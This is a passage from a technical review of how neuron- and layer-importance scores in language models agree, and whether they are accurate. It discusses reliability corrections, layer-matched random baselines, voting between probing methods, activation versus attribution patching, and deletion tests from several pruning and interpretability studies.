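If the standard errors in the example are 0.02 for the correlation, 0.03 for the reliability of 0.8 and 0.05 for the reliability of 0.5, the 95% interval is 0.69 to 0.89. Treating the reliabilities as exact would give 0.73 to 0.85. The formula assumes that the three estimates are independent. If the scores for every prompt are available, resampling the prompts and repeating the whole calculation is simpler.

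The correction becomes useless when reliability is very low. In Rouder and colleagues' simulations, where the true correlation was 0.80, corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1. Scores for single neurons in the pruning study had a reliability of about 0.11 after the Spearman-Brown adjustment. Two scores that noisy could have a correlation of at most about 0.11, and the correction would multiply any error in that correlation by about nine. Collecting more prompts or scoring groups of neurons would be better than correcting the correlation.

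There is no equally simple formula for top-k overlap, but a researcher can compare each score's top-k sets from two separate halves of the prompts. If a score's two top-100 sets have an overlap of 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 with another score, also measured across separate halves, is nearly as high as one could expect.

### What an agreement table should report

Results for the whole model can look good only because two scores prefer the same layers. Suppose two scores each select 1,000 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Random sets of that size share about 2 neurons. But if both scores take 500 neurons from each of the same two layers, they share about 35 by chance, even if they choose at random within those layers. In general, if the scores select $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ of the $n_\ell$ neurons in layer $\ell$, the expected number in common is

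$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

Correlations have the same problem. If a model has two equally large layers, and both scores rank every neuron in the later layer above every neuron in the earlier one, Spearman's correlation is 0.75 even if the order within each layer is random.

In real models, Eswar and colleagues found that relevance propagation and integrated gradients mostly selected rows in early and middle layers, while two scores based on weight size favoured later layers. Their random controls therefore selected the same number of rows from each layer as the score under test. To apply the same control to agreement, one replaces each score's selection with random neurons, keeping its count in every layer, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to get the average overlap by chance and its range.

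A stricter baseline also accounts for neurons that are selected on almost every prompt. It compares the neurons the first score selects on one prompt with those the second score selects on a different prompt. This preserves the layer counts and how often each neuron is selected, so any extra overlap when both scores use the same prompt shows that they agree about which neurons are important for that prompt in particular.

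Measured agreement also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after comparing the scores. Suppose one score gives neurons A and B values of 3 and 1 on the first prompt and 1 and 2 on the second. Another score gives them the same values with the prompts swapped. The two scores order the neurons differently on both prompts, but their averages are identical. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares scores for training documents, calculates Spearman, Kendall and rank-biased overlap for each test example and then averages them. For a neuron ranking based on a whole dataset, the main comparison is between averaged scores, and agreement on single prompts is a useful addition.

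For each pair of scores, the table should therefore include the following:

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| What differs | the target effect of each score, the choice in which they differ, and any shared ingredient |
| Correlation | Spearman's $\rho$ for the whole model and for each layer, with the treatment of ties |
| Top-k overlap | several values of $k$, for the whole model and for each layer |
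| Signs | the share of common neurons with matching signs |
| Random baseline | the average overlap and its range, with each layer's count preserved |
| Noise | each score's reliability and its overlap with itself on separate prompts |
| Corrected correlation | the value with its interval, next to the uncorrected one |

With 32 layers, the main table can give the median and range across layers, and an appendix can give the full results. If there are data for several tasks, measuring how much one score's selections overlap between tasks is also useful. Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks overlapped less when two methods were applied to the same task than when one method was applied to two different tasks.

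## How far do existing scores agree?

Published comparisons of neuron scores rarely report more than one or two of those entries. The two most detailed, from 2021 and 2023, used language models that are now several generations old. They compared scores for what a neuron encodes, meaning what someone could infer about the text from the neuron's activation. Comparisons in current models mostly test a gradient score against exact patching, and they cover attention heads or whole layers.

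### Six methods as voters

In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues used voting to compare six methods of ranking neurons. They had no list of correct neurons to check the rankings against, so they assumed that neurons chosen by several methods carry more information than the rest.

They studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, 12-layer models trained to fill in missing words. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in a layer's output vector, so their results don't transfer directly to MLP neurons. Each method ranks these neurons for a grammatical or semantic tag, such as "past-tense verb", by comparing words that have the tag with words that don't.

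| Method | What determines a neuron's rank |
|---|---|
| Probeless | its mean activation on tagged words minus its mean on other words |
| IoU | of the words that have the tag or make the neuron highly active, the share that do both |
| Lasso | its weight in a linear classifier that penalises the absolute size of weights |
| Ridge | its weight in a linear classifier that penalises squared weights |
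| LCA | its weight in a linear classifier with both penalties |
| Gaussian | how early a step-by-step search adds it to a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations |

Lasso and Ridge penalties can lead to different scores when neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 across them. The Lasso penalty is 1 however the weight is divided, so Lasso can keep either neuron and drop the other. The Ridge penalty is 1 if one neuron has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, so Ridge halves the score of each.

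Fan and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard index between a method's list of neurons and each of the other methods' lists. NeuronVote also accounts for order. It gives each neuron points for its place in the other methods' lists, makes a consensus list of the same length from the neurons with the most points, and computes the Jaccard index between that list and the method's own.

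NeuronVote can be much higher than AvgOverlap. Suppose method A lists neurons 1, 2 and 3, method B lists 1, 2 and 4, and method C lists 3, 1 and 5. A shares two neurons with each of the others, so its AvgOverlap is 0.5. If first, second and third place earn three, two and one points, B and C together give five points to neuron 1, three to neuron 3, two to neuron 2, and one each to neurons 4 and 5. The consensus list contains the same three neurons as A's, so A's NeuronVote is 1.

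The study covered 20 part-of-speech tags, 10 phrase tags and 3 semantic tags, with lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The table gives the part-of-speech results for BERT. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a new classifier predicted the tag from only the top 30 neurons.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Accuracy with 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.92 |
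| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 | not reported |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.93 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | not reported |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.81 |

Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their rankings, although according to the abstract this is true of the methods in general. In BERT, Probeless and LCA shared up to 66% of their top neurons, and LCA and Lasso up to 64%. Probeless had the highest AvgOverlap, 0.269, which corresponds to sharing roughly 42% of its list with another method. AvgOverlap was higher in RoBERTa, where it reached 0.47 for Probeless. Agreement was moderate overall, but all six methods agreed with the others more than random lists did.

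Gaussian was the clearest outlier. Ridge shared at most 29% of its neurons with any other method in BERT, possibly because it spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons. IoU and Probeless shared at most 30% of their neurons with each other, although both work directly from activations. Fan and colleagues suggest that IoU may select neurons that are active whether or not the word has the tag.

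Agreement also depended on the layer. In BERT, LCA's NeuronVote score fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. The AvgOverlap figures for the last layer are less trustworthy, because the appendix gives identical values for BERT and XLM-R for four of the six methods, which is probably a copying error.

### Do more votes mean more information?

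The assumption behind the voting is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes. Suppose that 10 of a layer's 768 neurons carry the information, and that each method selects each of these with probability 0.6 and any other neuron with probability 0.05. A neuron selected by one method then has a 14% chance of being one of the ten. If three methods select it independently, the chance rises to 96%, but if the three always make the same choices, it stays at 14%.

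The six methods are far from independent. Lasso, Ridge and LCA are the same linear classifier with different penalties, and all six methods use the same activations and tags. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and skew the result. They compared Probeless and LCA again using 15 different sets of voters. LCA scored higher with three of them, all of which included Lasso. With Lasso as the only voter, LCA scored 0.516 and Probeless 0.449.

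The study's own example of how to assess a new method shows the problem more clearly. MeanSelect takes the difference in means that Probeless uses and divides it by the neuron's range of activation:

$$\text{MeanSelect}(n) = \frac{\mu_{\text{tag}}(n) - \mu_{\text{other}}(n)}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

In every BERT layer except the last, MeanSelect had a higher AvgOverlap than any of the six original methods. Fan and colleagues treat this high agreement as a reason for confidence in MeanSelect, but much of it comes from Probeless, which has the same numerator. A slightly altered copy of one method can therefore score higher than all the original methods, whether or not the alteration is an improvement.

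The accuracy column doesn't support the assumption either. Ridge's neurons predicted the tag best, even though Ridge agreed with the other methods less than Probeless or Lasso did. Fan and colleagues object that a classifier test favours methods based on classifiers, and that 100 random neurons already give 92% accuracy. Both objections are fair, but Lasso is also based on a classifier and did worse than Ridge. The study reports no direct test, which would compare neurons with many votes to neurons with few, using a measure that none of the methods was built on.

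### Good probes and good rankings

Fan and colleagues' doubts about classifier tests came largely from Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a verb's tense, from a model's activations. Researchers usually ranked neurons with a probe, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe performed with only the top neurons, so a good result could come from either a good ranking or a good probe.

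To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov combined each ranking with two probes. The rankings came from the Gaussian method, a linear probe much like LCA, and Probeless, which they introduced. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random ranking. The main model was a multilingual version of BERT, and the test covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

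In almost half of the combinations, the normal rankings did better than the random one and the reversed rankings did worse, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some of these, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or reversed rankings than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe failed and the opposite happened.

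Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this by giving each word a random label and checking how well each probe learned the labels. The Gaussian probe learned them better than the linear one, so its high accuracy on real properties is weaker evidence about the neurons.

The linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but less accurate when it used many. The three rankings overlapped more than expected by chance in all 156 combinations, but the overlap expected by chance is small, about 1.7 neurons for three random top-100 lists from 768 neurons.

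### Encoded information and used information

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Antverg and Belinkov also changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons and checked whether the predicted word changed in the right way.

In most cases, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could be set to zero without changing the error rate, and the rankings did about equally well. The model could see the word it was predicting, which probably made its predictions hard to disturb.

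They then tried pushing the activations from one value of a property towards another. To change a word from value $z$, such as masculine, to $z'$, such as feminine, they set

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

where $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s mean activation on words with value $z$, and $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. A prediction counted as a success if it had the same dictionary form but a different value, such as "slept" for "sleeps".

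For Spanish gender in layer 2, changing the top 50 Probeless neurons succeeded on 37% of words, while setting the same neurons to zero never succeeded. The linear ranking reached 29% with 50 neurons and the Gaussian ranking 25% with 80. Probeless usually did best in multilingual BERT, although the linear ranking did about as well in XLM-R. The Gaussian ranking had done well when judged by a probe, but it was usually the weakest at identifying neurons the model used.

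These results clearly separate encoding from use, but they make Probeless look better than it should. Probeless ranks neurons by how much their mean activation differs between values of the property, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the same difference. For a property with two values, the intervention can therefore move the neurons Probeless ranks highest the furthest. A factor of 8 also pushes activations well beyond their usual values. A fairer test would move the neurons selected by each ranking the same total distance.

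### Gradient scores and exact patching in current models

More recent comparisons are usually between a score and an approximation of it. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared activation patching with its approximation, attribution patching, on the 5,120 attention heads of Llama 3.1 70B. The task was to continue a pattern such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" with "risk". On prompts with the pattern scrambled, they replaced each head's output with its mean output on intact prompts and measured the gain in the correct answer's probability.

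Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made the same comparison for layers in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instructions by substituting synonyms or more general words, reversing directions, naming absent objects, or deleting the text. They then patched the output of each layer's attention block and measured the change in error on the recorded movements.

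| Model | Units | Pearson | Spearman | Overlap at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | attention heads | 0.983 | 0.60 | 95% of top 20, 90% of top 50, 91% of top 150 |
| GR00T N1.7 | layers | 0.946 | 0.972 | not reported |
| π0.5 | layers | 0.089 | 0.097 | not reported |

In Llama, the two scores shared 19 of their top 20 heads, although random lists would rarely share even one. A few heads with large effects kept the Pearson correlation high. The Spearman correlation was much lower, probably because the order of the thousands of heads with effects close to zero is noisy. Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is good enough to select important heads, but that the complete rankings aren't interchangeable.

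In π0.5, neither correlation was significantly different from zero. The worst errors came from reversed directions. In four layers, attribution patching gave near-zero or slightly positive effects, while exact patching gave strongly negative ones. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251, which still wasn't significant, and barely changed the Pearson correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible. The two robot models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

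The high correlation in GR00T may somewhat overstate how well the scores agree, because it seems to combine results from all the kinds of changed instruction. If, in every layer, deleting the instruction has a larger effect than substituting a synonym, both scores will reflect that, even if they disagree about which layers matter most. Calculating the correlation separately for each kind of change would avoid this problem.

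The contrast between the two models shows that a gradient score can work almost perfectly in one model and fail in another that does a similar job. Checking a score on one model therefore doesn't show that it will work on another. None of these results shows how well the scores would agree on MLP neurons.

### When the target effects differ

Two scores can also disagree systematically because they measure different things. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared two common measures of layer importance. One is how much the loss rises when the model skips the layer. The other is how much the layer's weights change during fine-tuning on a new task.

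The rank correlation between the damage from skipping a layer and how much fine-tuning changed that layer was negative in every transformer tested with up to 14 billion parameters. Skipping early layers did the most damage, but fine-tuning changed late layers most. The correlation was close to zero in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and mostly positive in Mamba-style models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state instead of using attention. Leaving out the first layer weakened the negative correlations but didn't reverse them, and a different fine-tuning method gave correlations with the same signs.

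Neither ranking is wrong, since the first is relevant to removing layers and the second to choosing where to fine-tune. Among scores that take less compute, gradient-based scores in transformers agreed more closely with the damage from skipping a layer, while activation size agreed more closely with the amount of change in fine-tuning. If neurons behave like layers, a low correlation between a gradient score and activation size could come from the two scores tracking different effects, as well as from estimation error.

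Abbes and colleagues also cite a supposed impossibility result from 2017. They say it proves that no score can satisfy completeness, implementation invariance (the same scores for networks that compute the same function) and sensitivity together, which would make some conflict between scores unavoidable. Sensitivity means that a variable gets a nonzero score if it alone differs from the baseline and the output changes.

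*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Completeness implies sensitivity because, if only one variable differs from the baseline, that variable must receive the whole change in output. Implementation invariance holds because the method uses only the gradients of the function that the network computes.

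The conditions don't determine which score to use, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs that single out integrated gradients assume a particular class of methods and a particular path.

Pinier and colleagues provide newer evidence for the difference between encoding and use. They ranked heads by how similar their outputs were for prompts with the same abstract pattern, even when the words or format changed. Across 17 models, removing the top-ranked heads lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing random heads. The difference was larger, up to 42.6 points, for the heads that attribution patching ranked highest for their effect on the answer.

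### Single neurons in current models

There is little evidence on how far scores agree for MLP neurons in current language models. Zhang, Zheng and Wang's work on correcting gradient estimates is the closest match to the comparisons for heads and layers. Using gradient scores followed by exact checks, they found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Their result doesn't show how well complete neuron rankings agree, and other recent studies mostly address different questions.

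*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports nearly identical rankings from two versions of a score. Both versions multiply by the same gradient, so comparing them mainly tests whether the choice of reference value matters. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, neuron groups built from the gradients of two different outputs explained 8.88% and 8.74% of prompts, but the two scores may have selected different neurons.

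Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits of neurons by replacing their activations with either zeros or means. The accuracy drops from the two ablation methods had a correlation of 0.86 for circuits found with integrated gradients and 0.80 for those found with RelP, and were similar on average. This suggests that the choice of ablation method matters little for whole circuits, but each circuit contained the same neurons under both methods, so the results don't show whether the methods would rank individual neurons alike.

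Comparing scores against a known answer would be more informative than checking whether they agree with each other. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks by Chang and colleagues (2024) that test whether methods for locating memorised text find the right neurons. INJ tests whether a method finds a location that the researchers already know. DEL tests what happens when they remove the neurons a method selects. Removing them often also damaged the model's memory of other passages.

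Neuron-level correlations may be scarce partly because the effects are so small. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* measured how removing neurons changed the loss on reasoning text in a model with 250,880 MLP neurons. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest change distinguishable from rounding error. Because the reliability of these effects is only about 0.11, even a perfectly reliable gradient score could correlate with them at no more than about 0.33.

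Measuring larger groups of neurons is more reliable but can change the answer. The researchers removed 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, suggesting that the neurons were slightly harmful, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases. The researchers conclude that individual effects cancel instead of adding up. Most of those effects were too small to measure reliably, so a slight bias in each measurement could also have added up over 100 neurons and made the sums negative.

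## Does agreement show that a score is right?

Agreement can't show that a score is right, because two scores can make the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative. Suppose two scores are meant to estimate the same target effect, and each has a correlation of $v$ with the true effects. The correlation $r$ between the two scores then has a minimum:

$$r \ge 2v^2 - 1$$

If two scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. If their correlation with each other is only 0.2, they can't both have a correlation above 0.78 with the truth. But high agreement doesn't guarantee any correlation with the truth, because two scores can have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0 with the truth.

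### Shared mistakes

Suppose 20% of the variance in each of two scores comes from the true effects, 70% from a bias that both scores share, and 10% from independent random error. If these parts are unrelated, the scores correlate at 0.9 with each other but only at $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ with the true effects. Because the bias repeats on every set of prompts, both scores would also look reliable, and correcting for noise would raise the correlation between them from 0.9 to 1.

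The shared bias can come from the method. In the four-neuron network with $h_2 = 0.5$, gradient size, gradient times activation and attribution patching all give neuron 1 a score of 0 because of saturation, although removing the neuron lowers the output by 0.5.

The prompts can also make scores agree on a misleading result, even when one of the scores is exact ablation. Suppose every sentence in a subject-verb agreement dataset has a plural subject. A neuron that always pushes the model towards "are" helps on all of them, so every accurate score will rank it highly. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, the same neuron would hurt as often as it helped. Computing more scores on the plural sentences wouldn't reveal the problem.

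### Removing the neurons at either end of the ranking

Researchers usually check whether a score is right with a deletion test, in which they remove neurons and measure the damage. If the score is good, removing the $k$ lowest-ranked neurons should do little damage, and removing the $k$ highest-ranked should do a lot.

Removing neurons from the bottom of the ranking reveals different mistakes than removing them from the top. Removing the lowest-ranked neurons reveals important ones that the score missed, since losing a few of these can ruin the output. Removing the highest-ranked neurons is a weaker test. If all the damage comes from losing ten neurons, removing a top 100 made up of those ten and 90 idle ones does exactly as much damage as removing the best possible top 100.

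Both directions measure the joint effect of a set of neurons, which may not be what the score estimates. For example, exact single removal gives both duplicates in the four-neuron network a score of 0, so it would fail a test that removes them together, even though all its scores are correct. A deletion test is most useful for deciding which set of neurons to remove or keep.

### Tests that favour the score they judge

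A deletion test can also be circular. Suppose a researcher scores each neuron by the exact damage from setting it to zero, then evaluates the ranking by setting the top neuron to zero on the same prompts. No other score can do better, because the test repeats the measurement that produced the ranking. If the test sets several neurons to zero at once, interactions between them make the result less certain, but the score still has a large advantage.

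A deletion test favors whichever score uses the same replacement value as the test. This isn't a problem if the question is how well a fast score approximates zero ablation, since exact zero ablation is then the right answer. But agreement with the test can't show that zero ablation is the right target. For example, if a neuron has the same activation on every input, a score that replaces the activation with zero can be high, while a score that replaces it with its mean is 0 because the mean equals the activation.

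Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, ran an early comparison of this kind on MLP neurons. They wanted scores that need only one forward pass per sentence, and their own was

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $v$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, $x$ is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output, and $w$ is the correct token. The probabilities come from applying the model's final matrix without running the later layers. Unlike direct logit attribution, the score depends on what the residual stream already contains.

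One study compared its own score with seven others on factual questions with answers such as languages, capitals and colours. For each question, the researchers set the ten neurons ranked highest by each score to zero and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In both GPT-2 large and Llama 7B, the probability fell most when the study's own score chose the neurons. Setting the ten neurons with the largest activations to zero raised the probability slightly, which suggests that many of those neurons supported competing words.

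The test is partly circular. The score estimates how much a neuron adds to the log probability of the correct token, and the test measures that token's probability and log probability on the same sentence after the neurons are removed. The main difference is that the test includes the later layers. The comparison also left out gradient-based scores, so it supports the narrower conclusion that activation size and output length are poor ways to choose ten neurons for a fact.

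*NEAT* later compared most of these scores on GPT-2 large and got a different order. It looked for neurons related to hate speech, removed ten of them, and measured the probability of the last token in hateful comments. The table shows the average probability next to the results for factual questions.

| Score used to choose ten neurons | Facts, GPT-2 large | Facts, Llama 7B | Hateful comments, GPT-2 large |
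|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% | not reported |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% | 85.3% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% | 0.7% |
| Activation size times output length | 8.1% | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Output length | 7.1% | 21.3% | 98.7% |
| *NEAT* | not tested | not tested | 0.0005% |

In Yu and Ananiadou's test on facts, activation size was the worst score for GPT-2 large, but in *NEAT*'s test on hateful comments, only *NEAT*'s own score lowered the probability more than activation size did. The two tests differ in several ways. Yu and Ananiadou chose neurons separately for each sentence, while *NEAT* also tested neurons chosen from one sentence on another. *NEAT* may also have implemented some of the scores differently.

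The ranking of the scores also depends on the output measure. By average log probability, choosing neurons with the score from Yu and Ananiadou did far more damage to the hateful comments than choosing them by activation size (−10.9 compared with −5.2). This is probably because it left about one sentence in ten almost intact and ruined the rest. If one sentence in ten has a probability near 1 and the others are near 0, the average probability is still about 10%, but the intact sentence has little effect on the average log probability.

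*NEAT*'s own score is more circular. It averages the model's final representations of 2,000 hateful sentences, feeds this average into the model, and sets each neuron's output weights to zero in turn. A neuron's score is the total change in the log probabilities of a list of hate-related words. The test then sets the selected neurons to zero on ten of the same sentences. Since the model had given the final token a probability close to 1, any ten neurons whose removal damaged the model's predictions in general would have done well. The test includes no neutral sentences to rule this out.

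*NEAT*'s experiment on gender has a better control. Removing 11 neurons associated with men reduced accuracy on men's biographies from 98.4% to 5.0%, while accuracy on women's rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. Removing 11 neurons associated with women reduced accuracy on women's biographies to 2.9%, while accuracy on men's fell to 96.5%. General damage to the model would probably have sharply lowered accuracy on both groups. But the selection of neurons and the test both use the probabilities of gendered words, so the result shows specific control over those words and is weaker evidence about how the model represents gender.

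### A stable score that fails

Eswar and colleagues ran a much larger deletion test on five models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They compared seven ways of ranking the rows of weight matrices: 

- a random ranking;
- the average size of a row's weights;
- Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input;
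- the mean size of the row's output, which they call mean activation;
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in the AttnLRP version;
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps;
- a combination of LRP and integrated gradients.

They calculated the scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia. Then they set between 5% and 90% of the rows to zero, starting from either end of the ranking, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

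A row produces one output of a weight matrix, so it isn't the same as an MLP neuron. Rows correspond most closely to neurons in the gated MLP, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each from its own row. Setting either row to zero therefore removes the neuron. These gated MLP rows make up two thirds of the 1,376,256 rows tested in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest belong to attention or produce the MLP block's output.

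Mean activation on rows also differs from neuron activation. If a row outputs −5, SiLU turns that into about −0.03, so the neuron is almost inactive even though the row's output is large in magnitude.

Stability is how closely scores from 8 passages match scores from all 128. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. The third column averages each score's published rank correlations with the other four scores in the table.

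| Score | Stability, 8 vs 128 passages | Average correlation with other scores | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | uses no text | 0.20 | 1,050,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.15 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.20 | 139,874 |
| LRP | 0.913 | −0.11 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | −0.18 | 98 |

Mean activation gave almost the same ranking from 8 passages as from 128, yet removing the 30% of rows it ranked lowest made Llama 3.1 perform slightly worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000. LRP and integrated gradients gave less stable rankings, but removing the rows they ranked lowest did far less damage.

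A score can be stable without being right. Weight size doesn't depend on the text, so its ranking can't change with a new sample, yet it was the worst score in the table. Wanda is nearly as stable because the weights account for much of its score, and using more passages made its selection worse, raising perplexity from 197,000 to 360,000. More passages improved LRP and integrated gradients.

Stability alone is therefore no reason to prefer one score over another. It still matters for an otherwise good score, since an unstable ranking can't be accurate on every sample. All the scores here were fairly stable by rank correlation. They differed more in how stable their lowest 30% of rows were, with a Jaccard index between the two samples of 0.93 for mean activation and 0.64 for LRP.

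Agreement between scores was just as misleading. Wanda and mean activation had a rank correlation of 0.88, while LRP and integrated gradients had one of 0.65. Their lowest-ranked 30% showed the same pattern:

| Pair of scores | Jaccard index, attention rows | Jaccard index, MLP rows |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda and mean activation | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| LRP and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Ranking the scores by how well each agreed with the others would have put mean activation first and integrated gradients last. This is evidence against the assumption behind Fan and colleagues' voting method, at least for this set of scores. Adding several more gradient-based scores would have changed the vote's result without changing any score's accuracy.

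The correlation between Wanda and integrated gradients was −0.58. By the formula at the start of the section, the two scores can't both have a rank correlation above 0.46 with the same true effects. The deletion test suggests that Wanda is the worse of the two.

Even the more successful scores left the model badly damaged. A perplexity of 98 is still about nine times that of the intact model, and at 830 the model is barely usable. On eight question-answering and language tasks, average accuracy fell from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients and to 29% with LRP. Removing random rows gave 32%, so LRP did no better than random selection on these tasks.

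Removing fewer rows gives a fairer comparison. At 10%, perplexity was 18 with integrated gradients, 219 with LRP and 8,689 with mean activation. In Gemma 3 12B, however, removing the lowest 10% by mean activation or Wanda left perplexity at 19.0, the same as the intact model's, which suggests that those rows did nothing on this text. Using LRP raised it to 36, and using integrated gradients raised it to 57. Removing 20% by either of the simple scores ruined the model, so a test at a single removal rate could have led to opposite conclusions about them, depending on the rate.

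Ranking all the rows together may be part of why mean activation failed. Different matrices produce outputs of very different sizes, so the lowest 30% could include most of an important matrix whose outputs are small. Choosing the lowest rows within each matrix would test this.

In a separate experiment, Eswar and colleagues removed rows chosen by attribution scores so that models would refuse harmful requests more often. Removing random rows from the same layers had much less effect.

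### Finding the right layers or the right rows

Some layers can lose many more rows than others before the model fails. A score could therefore do well just because its lowest-ranked rows are mostly in those layers, even if its ranking within each layer were no better than random.

Eswar and colleagues tested this by counting how many rows were removed from each layer when they pruned by a score, then removing the same number from each layer at random. The table gives perplexity after removing 30% of all rows.

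| Rows removed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random, same layer counts as integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Lowest by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random, same layer counts as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| Random from the whole model | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |

For integrated gradients, the choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered. For LRP, random rows from the same layers did slightly less damage than the rows LRP chose. Almost all of LRP's advantage over a random ranking therefore came from how many rows it took from each layer.

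Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with their combined ranking, which did better than either, and conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain its success. That is true of the combined ranking, but at the low end of LRP's own ranking, the same results are no evidence that LRP orders rows well within layers. At the high end, removing LRP's top 30% from Llama gave a perplexity of 8.3 million, compared with 494,000 when the same number of rows was removed at random from each layer, although the model was useless in both cases.

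One random draw isn't enough for a control of this kind. When Eswar and colleagues removed 5% of Llama's rows at random, perplexity averaged 101 over one set of three draws and 5,647 over another. A few critical rows can determine the result, so it would be better to report the distribution over many draws.

### Testing groups of neurons

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* has the most extensive comparison on MLP neurons. It used eight scores to build groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and tested whether each group was necessary and sufficient for a prediction. It compared the scores by the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one of the first 10,000 groups passed.

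| Score used to build the groups | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, for the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient, for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient, for the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation size times output length | 2.74% |
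| Activation size | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

The gradient accounts for most of the difference, and multiplying it by the activation helps further. Every score selected five neurons per layer, so differences in scale between layers can't explain why activation size did badly.

The shuffled groups still contain neurons that the best score, activation times gradient, had selected, though. The researchers took groups built with this score, kept those that had explained at least one prompt, and exchanged their members within each layer. Activation size did slightly worse than these shuffled groups, which doesn't show that it did worse than random neurons.

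The test also favours the winning score, activation times gradient, to some extent. It measures how the model's predictions change when neurons are set to zero, and activation times gradient is a first-order estimate of that change. A group is tested only on prompts where the score selected at least one of its members, so the score influences both the groups and the prompts used to judge them. Requiring a group to be sufficient makes the test less circular, because removing a single neuron cannot show that a group works on its own.

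A second experiment in the study compared the neurons the score ranked highest with 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had earlier identified as taking part in adding numbers. Feucht and colleagues learned which directions in the model's activations carried the numbers, then chose neurons whose output weights pointed in those directions. The new study ranked the neurons in that layer by activation times gradient on 256 prompts of each kind and checked the top 40 against those 28.

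| Task | Known neurons in the top 40 |
|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 |
| Hours | 20 of 26 |
| Months | 13 of 16 |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 |

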